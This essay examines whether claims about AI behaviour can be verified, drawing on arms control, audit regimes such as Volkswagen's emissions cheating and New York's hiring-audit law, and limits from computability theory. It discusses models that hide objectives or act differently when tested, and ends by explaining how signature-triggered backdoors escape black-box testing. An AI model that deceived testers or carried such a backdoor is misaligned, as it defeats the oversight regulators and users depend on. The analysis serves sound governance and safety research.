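# Can the Behaviour of AI Systems Be Verified?

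## The claim that AI behaviour can be verified

Verification means establishing, from evidence one has reason to trust, that another party's claim is true. Lenders verify a borrower's income, and states that sign arms treaties verify each other's declarations of missiles. Claims about AI come from the companies that build large models and, increasingly, from governments. A company may claim that its model will not help anyone build a weapon. A government may claim that no laboratory on its territory is training a model above an agreed size. Rules often depend on whether outsiders can check such claims. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that companies subject to a rule want their rivals to be subject to it too, and that countries may decline to restrain their own firms unless they can see other countries doing the same.

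Modern AI models are hard to check because their behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the training data. An engineer who reads the weights cannot tell from them how the model will respond to a new question. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), accepts that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers.

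### Tooth-brushing and nuclear arms

Ben Harack, who is affiliated with the Oxford initiative, argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that verification can still work. The article, written for the American law and security publication Lawfare, begins with two kinds of rule-checking. A parent who wants to know whether a child has brushed its teeth needs no special tools, because brushing is fairly obvious and children fake it badly. Governments had to build many tools to control nuclear arms, because information about a nuclear-armed state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. The need for tools depends on how complete, sensitive and hidden the information is, and has little to do with how much the rule matters. Ordinary compliance checking mostly resembles the parent's case. For example, a hygiene inspector reads the thermometer in a restaurant's fridge, compares it with a written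 limit, and learns nothing that the owner badly needs to hide.

Harack puts AI closer to the arsenal because of the size of the industry, the complexity of the technology and the rivalry between states. The supply chain runs from chip factories through cloud providers and model developers to users, and most of the parties along it have commercial or political reasons to restrict what others learn. The Oxford initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools.

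The article builds on a much longer 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which explains why watching from a distance is not enough. Satellites can show the rough size of a data centre. But the number and type of its chips do not reveal which calculations they perform, because the same chips can serve many purposes. A developer might also split one large training run into a thousand small jobs. Spies may find out more, but a government that publishes their findings risks exposing their methods. So a state that wants to know whether another state's computations follow a rule needs that state's cooperation. Harack and colleagues call the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. In a treaty, each state is usually both.

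Harack thinks verification is possible partly because cryptographers have found ways to run agreed code on private data and prove the result without handing over the data. Confidential computing, which runs code inside protected hardware, is a commercial form of this. The longer report adds physical reasons. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on one Dutch firm, ASML, for their lithography machines, and a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates fabrication. Training even a middling AI system costs at least tens of millions of dollars and takes place in buildings that are hard to hide, whereas someone can write a cyberweapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

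Harack concludes that verifying behaviour in AI "is possible, but it is not trivial". He thinks existing tools are good enough to make a start with commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined great power. Harack and colleagues estimate that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons.

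Some writers reject the comparison with arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose the policy outright. An essay from NIPP, the American defence think tank that hosts their paper, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs: computing power, factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to any treaty that tries to count models, but a weaker one to Harack, who compares the position of the verifier and, like NIPP, focuses on inputs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more careful than either and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". The tools for reasoning about inspection and secrecy carry over, but the shared vulnerability that made some nuclear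 agreements attractive may not. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel the two leading AI powers agreed on in September 2026 include no verification mechanism, so they have not yet put the comparison to the test.

### Two meanings of behaviour

"Behaviour" in this debate covers both what a model does, meaning the answers it gives and the actions it takes, and what people do with models and computers, such as which data a company trained on, which tests it ran, or how many chips a state is using. Harack and colleagues sort possible rules into those about how developers create models, how models behave, and how their owners deploy and control them. Only the second group concerns the model's own conduct, but their report deliberately emphasises how models are made more than how they are used.

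The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes much the same distinction. It grants that model properties are hard to verify, but lists things a verifier could check now or soon, all of which concern the conduct of the developer or operator: the amount of computing power and its division between training and use, the approximate location of the machines, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed a declared protocol for safety testing.

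Harack switches between the two meanings without always saying so. Most of his examples concern builders and operators, such as a state showing that its civilian computers do no military work. But he also suggests that developers could show that their models "will not lie to customers and regulators in their chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. Protected hardware could prove that a particular honesty test ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. The step from that score to "will not lie" is probably the weakest in the article, because whether it is justified depends on the test, however good the hardware is.

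### Six claims, from easiest to hardest

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. The wording of a claim matters a good deal because it affects what evidence can establish it. One good demonstration can establish a presence claim (that a system can do or does something), but no single demonstration can establish an absence claim (that a system never does something or lacks some property).

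Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines and must not give lethal dosing advice. The company is the prover and a health regulator is the verifier. The company might make any of six claims, listed from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Claim | What the company tells the regulator | Whose behaviour | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model now answering patients is the one we tested in March | The company's | Presence |
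| Tests | We put these 5,000 dosing questions to it and got these answers | The company's | Presence |
| Ability | It can work out a safe dose from a child's weight | The model's | Presence |
| Rate | It gives lethal advice in at most one conversation in 100,000 | The model's | Absence above a stated rate |
| Never | It never gives lethal advice | The model's | Absence |
| No hidden objective | No goal that it conceals shapes its advice | The model's | Absence |

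Identity is the easiest to verify because a model is a file. The company can compute a short value from the weights, called a cryptographic commitment, which fixes their content without disclosing it. If the value for the model in service matches the value for the tested model, the weights are the same. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists a claim of this kind, that the model running on a given set of computers is a specific one that passed certain evaluations. The difficulty is making sure that the value comes from the model patients use and not from a spare copy. The claim also has to cover the software around the model, since the same weights may give different advice with different instructions.

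The company can support its claim that tests took place with records, or by letting the regulator ask the questions again. Omission is harder to catch, because a company that ran twenty tests can report only the best five without saying anything false about them. A prover who knows the questions in advance can also train a model to pass only those questions, which Harack describes as teaching to the test. This gives the verifier reason to keep some of its questions secret.

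An ability needs a definition before anyone can verify it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical one, on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Success is therefore strong evidence. If the chatbot gets the dose right for a few hundred children whose details it has never seen, the regulator can treat its ability to do so as settled. Failure is much weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model a better harness, meaning the software around a model in a test, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of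 them when allowed several. The first result had understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

A claim about a rate makes sense only for a stated population of conversations. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of questions correctly will do about as well on further questions from that set. But patients' questions do not come from such a set. Where a tester might ask for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a frightened parent might misspell the drug, mix two languages and leave out the child's age. The figure of one in 100,000 holds for patients only to the extent that the test conversations resemble theirs.

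A claim that the system will never give a lethal answer covers every possible message, not just those from a particular population, so testing has no stopping point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^94 possible messages of twenty pieces, and patients write longer ones. The company cannot prove the claim by collecting safe answers, however many it gathers, although the regulator could refute it with a single lethal one.

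The claim that the chatbot has no hidden objective is even harder to verify, because it concerns the causes of the advice as well as the advice itself. Someone might have trained the chatbot to push one manufacturer's painkiller, sometimes at doses that are too high, except when a conversation looks like a test. Every answer the regulator collects could then be faultless. Even a bad answer would not prove a hidden objective, since it might be a simple mistake. Testers can stage situations in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm unobserved, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that these tests can expose a misaligned model but cannot certify a sound one. They wrote in 2024 that the field lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring such propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries,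 still lists among its research priorities tests that resist evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### What the verifier can touch

Verification depends heavily on how much access the prover gives the verifier. With black-box access, the verifier can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the verifier inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain that white-box access lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little further). Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that an auditor can fine-tune a model to check whether doing so undermines the guardrails the developer trained into it. Casper and colleagues also discuss what they call outside-the-box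 access, which covers such things as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the weakest form of access but also the minimum an audit should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. According to Harack, developers now generally give evaluators only this kind of access. With it, the health regulator could establish that the chatbot can calculate doses and estimate how often it errs. The regulator would struggle to tell whether the company had swapped the model since March, and would be unlikely to find a concealed goal. White-box access would help with both, but checking the last two claims in the table would still not be routine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are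 still inadequate for giving other parties reliable verification.

### The burden of proof

Harack and colleagues treat it as a general feature of verification that presence is easier to prove than absence. A state that wants to prove it has an AI capability can simply use it, just as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state that wants to prove it lacks the capability must assemble a large and varied body of evidence, and may still fail to convince others. Although it can give a credible account of what a known team of researchers does, it can hardly show that no other team exists.

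The burden falls on the prover because the verifier can raise a doubt with very little effort. The regulator only has to ask about one more drug, one more language or one more way of disguising the question, and the company has to account for them all.

Harack and colleagues apply three methods from arms inspection to AI. First, the parties declare their sites, equipment and activities, which gives inspectors a finite list to check. Second, there are separate searches, including intelligence work, for anything missing from the list. Third, inspectors account for the use of a limited resource. If a country has a million advanced chips and can account for the work of 950,000, any secret project has at most 50,000 to run on, unless a hidden factory has made more.

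Counting down works for chips and therefore for the conduct of states and companies. It has no obvious counterpart for the conduct of a model, because there is no fixed set of questions to work through. A developer can sometimes get round this by making a narrower promise that can be checked. For example, the company could place a simple conventional program between the chatbot and the patient to block any message naming a dose above the limit in a pharmacist's table. The regulator can read that program and confirm that it is running, although it would not block advice to "take the whole packet".

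Where no such substitute exists, some doubt remains, and the parties have to decide how much to accept. Daley, who writes that "We will not prove the negative", recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Similarly, the health regulator's testers can estimate how many lethal answers in a million conversations their evidence leaves possible, but the regulator must decide how many to accept.

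## The record of audits in other fields and under AI laws

Governments have long used inspections and audits to check food, aircraft, accounts and cars, and recent AI laws borrow heavily from these methods. How much the methods can establish about AI depends on what made them work in other fields.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, eight from the United States and one from the European Union. The American regimes cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The EU regime covers large online platforms. A preprint of the same study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), describes how each regime carries out its checks. Only the aircraft and medical software regimes run experiments under real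 conditions of use. Radio regulators rely on inspections and tests in a stand-in environment, while financial regulators use simulations and check a firm's logic from outside. The study does not measure how well these arrangements work.

### What ordinary checks rely on

Ordinary checks tend to be reliable when five conditions hold. The first is that the rule specifies something an inspector can observe. A laboratory can measure how strongly a radio device transmits on a given frequency and compare the reading with a limit. It could not check whether a device met a rule that devices must be "safe" until someone had defined "safe" in numbers.

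The part the inspector examines must also represent the rest. A laboratory tests one wireless headset, and the result holds for a million others because the factory builds them all to the same design. A financial auditor reads a sample of invoices and draws conclusions about the others.

An inspection remains valid only if the object does not significantly change afterwards. Aircraft regulators approve a design, and the manufacturer must return to them before making a significant change. Boeing analysed the safety of a flight-control program on the 737 MAX for the regulator, then made the program about four times as powerful without supplying a corrected analysis. The program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

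The object must not behave differently because someone is inspecting it. Fridges and invoices meet this condition without anyone having to think about it.

Lastly, the inspector needs a right to see the records. In several of the nine regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned enough from continued access to firms' information to write more standardised guidelines. Without such a right, they depend on what firms choose to share. Stein and colleagues give two examples of firms that withheld what they knew: oil companies with their climate research, and the financial auditors in the Enron scandal.

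Even when all five conditions hold, the inspector has to be willing to report what he finds. Stein and colleagues write that an auditor needs independence, resources, competence and access, and that one chosen by the company being audited has a reason to be lenient, since the company will choose again next year. They cite a field experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements as a check. Although the limit and the instruments were the same for both groups of plants, these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and their plants cut their pollution.

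Failing to meet even one of the five conditions can be enough to defeat a check, and an AI model can fail to meet all five at once. Nobody can measure a hidden objective directly, and the test questions may not resemble what users ask. Developers keep updating models and the software around them, a model may recognise a test, and outsiders seldom see much more than the model's answers.

### Cars that recognised the test

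US rules limited a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, to 0.07 grams per mile. Volkswagen's diesels passed the laboratory test for new models, in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analysed its exhaust.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable gas analysers to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on Californian roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, paid for the work and expected the cars to do well. A BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test at a Californian state laboratory.

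In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained why the cars polluted more on the road than in tests. Their software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. These readings could reveal a test because a car being tested runs on rollers, follows a known pattern of speeds and isn't steered. The software ran the emission controls in full when the readings matched a test and reduced them on the road. The agency counted about 480,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later put the number worldwide at 11 million.

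The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but this explanation came more than a year later. After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars and changed their software, but emissions stayed high. The company admitted the deception only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale.

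The laboratory instruments correctly measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars during the test, but it was a mistake to assume that the cars behaved the same way outside. Road measurements exposed the difference because the software could not distinguish a researcher's drive from a commute. A few trips were enough, since the cars emitted nitrogen oxides on every mile. Watching an AI model in ordinary use is less reliable. A lethal answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations is unlikely to show up in an afternoon of monitoring, and a patient may already have read it by the time it does. An AI model may also learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

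### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, whereas Volkswagen never disputed that the emissions rules applied to its cars. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to calculate the tool's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although the city's law sets no minimum. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

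Even a check this simple can be hard to enforce, because the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that other factors support. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether they are covered.

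*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did with this discretion. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students were trained to search for audits and notices as a job-seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. When the researchers wrote to employers to check the results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

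The study does not show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, because it judges its tool to be outside the law, because it is still looking for an auditor, or because its audit was unflattering. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to post one. In effect, every employer that posts nothing is making an absence claim, that it uses no tool the law covers, and the law gives outsiders no way to check it. The researchers could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody knew how many employers the law covered.

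The published audits probably give too favourable a picture as well. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but employees of audit firms said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of the firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can cost less than publishing it, because the maximum fine for a violation is $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

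Even a posted audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. The city's rules allow employers to pool their data with other users of the same software, and some posted the vendor's report, so the 18 audits included only 13 distinct ones. A ratio calculated from other companies' applicants may not hold for the employer's own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer and its auditor usually have no access to the vendor's training data or the tool's internal workings.

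The city's enforcement also had problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report violations, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

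Those 32 audits were public, so greater access would not have helped. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. By contrast, Stein and colleagues report that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself. New York's department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

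The failures in New York all concern the conduct of employers and officials, and a better law could fix most of them. For instance, it could require all employers above a certain size to declare which hiring software they use, and collect the audits in one public register. The impact ratio itself is sound enough for what it measures.

### What the AI laws ask for

Lawmakers who regulate the largest AI developers have generally chosen thresholds that are harder to dispute. According to the law firm Cooley, the Illinois law SB 315 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and outsiders can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and the length of the training run, although the developer makes the official count.

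Parts of the EU's AI Act are more open to dispute. The Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, but a provider may conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk if it records its reasons. Providers also carry out the required conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk systems. The danger, as with Local Law 144, is that companies can decide the rules don't apply to them, though a written record gives a regulator something to examine later.

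| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Who checks | What the checker could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand access to the model | Whether the tests took place and what the model did in them |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on assessments of catastrophic risk; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's attorney general, in court | Whether the documents exist and whether the company followed them |
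| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires, who must be free of specified conflicts of interest | Whether the company substantially complied and its internal controls work |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor | Whether the promised arrangements exist |

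The last column mostly describes the behaviour of developers. Suppose a company's published framework says that it will not release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. An auditor in Illinois could look up the score, the date of the test and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. These are ordinary checks, and SB 315 is an advance on the California law because someone outside the company will make them every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits of large developers. But the auditor cannot learn from the minutes whether a model that scored below the limit could still help someone build a weapon.

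Cooley expects auditors under the Illinois law to look beyond paperwork and ask developers to demonstrate the "actual effectiveness" of their safeguards. This is practical for some safeguards. If a filter is supposed to block questions about nerve agents, an auditor can send it several thousand such questions and count how many get through. A safeguard against a model that misbehaves only when nothing in its input suggests it is being observed would be much harder to test this way.

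The amount of labour required also differs. In a preprint, Stein and colleagues estimate that documenting a developer's quality-management procedures takes one person two to eight weeks, while having experts probe a single model for dangerous abilities could, within a few years, take 10 to 100 people a month. These rough figures from 2024 help explain why they suggest dividing the work between private auditors and government. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security and run standard tests on models. Government bodies, or experts they appoint, would carry out the tests that concern national security or require access to the model's internals. For a country with an AI industry the size of America's, that could require hundreds of staff.

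The Illinois auditor will have the developer as a client, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat. To limit the effect of this relationship, the law requires the developer to give the report to a state agency and the attorney general, and to publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days. Having the state choose the auditor would probably help more.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has weaker protections. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A diligent auditor could still learn a good deal under it. But if the auditor found a serious problem and the company disagreed, nobody would have power like that of the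 American regulators who could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next models.

### Twenty-one instruments compared

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticise such rules more broadly, arguing that governments increasingly ask for assurance that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape its operators' control, and then accept test results as proof. A hospital chatbot that hid an objective during tests would produce the same results as one with no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for narrower purposes, such as showing that a model has an ability or measuring its bias.

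To show how widespread the problem is, they listed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world. They recorded what evidence each one accepts and how much access to the model that evidence requires, on a scale that starts at black-box access. They then compared this with the access that four leading outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if independent parties can already check what it requires, amber if they could under special access arrangements, and red if they would need access that evaluators do not have at scale.

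Sixteen of the 21 instruments were rated amber. The three rated red were California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. One UN resolution was given no colour. Only Singapore, whose AI Verify programme asks for tests of specific properties such as robustness and bias, was rated partly green. The paper discusses seven of the instruments in detail as "anchor cases", and each of them asks for at least one thing that outsiders could not check.

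The colours depend a good deal on interpretation. The inventory records the same level of access for SB 53 as for the EU's rules on the most capable models, yet SB 53 is red and the EU's rules are amber. Japan's guidelines are also amber, although they assume only black-box access, which outside evaluators have. The colours seem to follow what Seth and Sankarapu think each instrument implicitly promises. They mark SB 53 red because they think it presumes developers can show that their models have no hidden objectives. The statute requires developers to assess and report on catastrophic risks, and a reader who took it as a disclosure law might well have marked it green. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly judgement and that many regulators ask for a documented process because they know they cannot get certainty.

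They also acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they write that it contains no civil penalties, when the law allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. They count four red entries in the text, but the table has three, and they include a strategy that the United Arab Emirates published in 2017 among the instruments adopted since 2019. The authors work for Lexsi Labs, part of a company that sells software for interpreting and monitoring AI models, and they recommend that evaluators collect evidence from inside models, starting with a voluntary pilot. Their employer could benefit if regulators took the advice. None of this affects the argument about identical test records, which doesn't depend on the inventory,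 but the inventory is weak evidence of what the 21 instruments require.

Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that AI should not have to meet a stricter standard than aviation and medicine, where regulators accept tests and a reasoned case that the remaining risk is low, and people board aircraft on that basis. They answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these have to cope with. For example, an aircraft manufacturer shows that a wing can carry one and a half times the greatest load it should ever meet in service, but nobody knows how to test a chatbot with a question one and a half times as hard as any it will ever meet. This reply is convincing for wings but less convincing for whole aircraft, which also contain a lot of software. The 737 MAX went wrong because of a program and a company's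 failure to report a change to it, and no law of physics prevented either.

Seth and Sankarapu name two findings that would change their minds over the next two or three years. One is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. The other is that, in trials, evidence from inside a model proves no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing a sound model from a cleverly deceptive one. Both conditions are reasonable, but it would be hard to tell whether the first had been met, because nobody can count the hidden objectives that evaluators have missed.

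Their remaining condition is that oversight bodies come to accept records of a developer's procedures as enough to support claims that a dangerous property is absent. This seems too easy to satisfy, because a regulator can accept bad evidence. New York's department accepted 31 of the 32 bias audits it examined.

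## Mathematical limits on proving how a program will behave

A mathematical proof can cover every case, whereas an auditor examines only some. If someone could prove that the hospital chatbot never gives lethal advice, the regulator would not need to worry about questions the testers had left out. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a specified way. How much this matters for AI depends on the system, the property to be proved and what the developer is willing to give up. The results in this section concern what a model does, except where a proof about a developer's conduct can substitute for one about the model.

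### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

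Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Rice's theorem therefore applies to "never gives lethal advice", but not to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

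A chatbot built around an arbitrary program M, which may or may not stop, shows why the theorem holds in this case. All possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the chatbot receives question n, it first runs M for n steps. If M has not stopped by then, the chatbot gives a safe answer; otherwise, it recommends a lethal dose. So if M stops after four million steps, question 4,000,000 and all later ones get lethal answers, and if M never stops, every answer is safe. A perfect safety checker for chatbots could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a reduction of this kind to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, even if a perfect "judge" program could say whether each single answer was acceptable.

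*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that, for simple prohibitions, running a program for long enough will expose any violation, but no method can confirm the absence of violations in every program that complies. For a rule that a program must keep a secret, or must eventually answer everyone, no method can confirm every violation either.

One of his examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742, holds that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. The program is easy to understand, but nobody can currently prove that it will never perform the forbidden action.

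These limits do not rule out proofs about particular programs. A program that always prints "Ask a pharmacist" is plainly safe. Hard cases may also be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. These results are only mildly reassuring, because random programs have little in common with trained networks, and regulators who worry about hidden objectives are concerned with systems that behave as though someone had designed them to defeat the test.

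### Finite models and agents

The halting problem arises because programs may use unlimited time and memory. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops. As Melo and colleagues point out, if the input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge each output, so whether any output is unacceptable is decidable. But a model that accepts 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible inputs. A computer checking a trillion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30.

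Checking a program by reading its code is not always much faster than running it. Pérez-Acle proves that even when programs have a time limit, a checker that is always right must sometimes take almost that long to check one. Otherwise, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and still has time to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Memory and tools make a system less bounded. An agent calls a model repeatedly, saves notes and may run code it has written. Melo and colleagues warn that a model that always stops can become part of an agent that does not, if the agent keeps going until the model produces some particular output. A cap on the number of steps prevents this, but the agent can still go through a vast number of sequences of actions. Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the computer running the agent, because its memory is finite. In practice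 this makes little difference, since a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2^m states, and a single kilobyte allows more than 10^2,400.

Complexity theory describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites this result among the obstacles to verifying alignment. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90. Running the network on a given input quickly shows whether that input violates the property. However, every known method that always finds a violation or rules one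 out takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, obtained a harsher result for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They studied a simplified version in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text, and proved that two questions about such transformers are EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that the time needed to answer them grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^N). The first question is whether any input makes the transformer answer "yes". The second is whether two transformers give the same answer to every input, which a regulator would want to know after an update that was supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

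The problem is hard because a small transformer can count up to a doubly exponential number, so the shortest input that triggers a response may be astronomically long. Deployed models accept inputs of limited length, so a trigger that long could never reach them, and the theorem probably overstates the difficulty for real models. Like the result on ReLU networks, it also concerns the worst case and does not show that any model a company has trained is a hard case.

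### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer can produce the hard cases on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor makes a classifier give whatever answer its trainer wants when an input contains a secret pattern.

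The first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The trainer adds a component to the network that checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If there is one, the network changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An auditor with black-box access would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. The proof depends on the existence of secure signatures, as does online banking.

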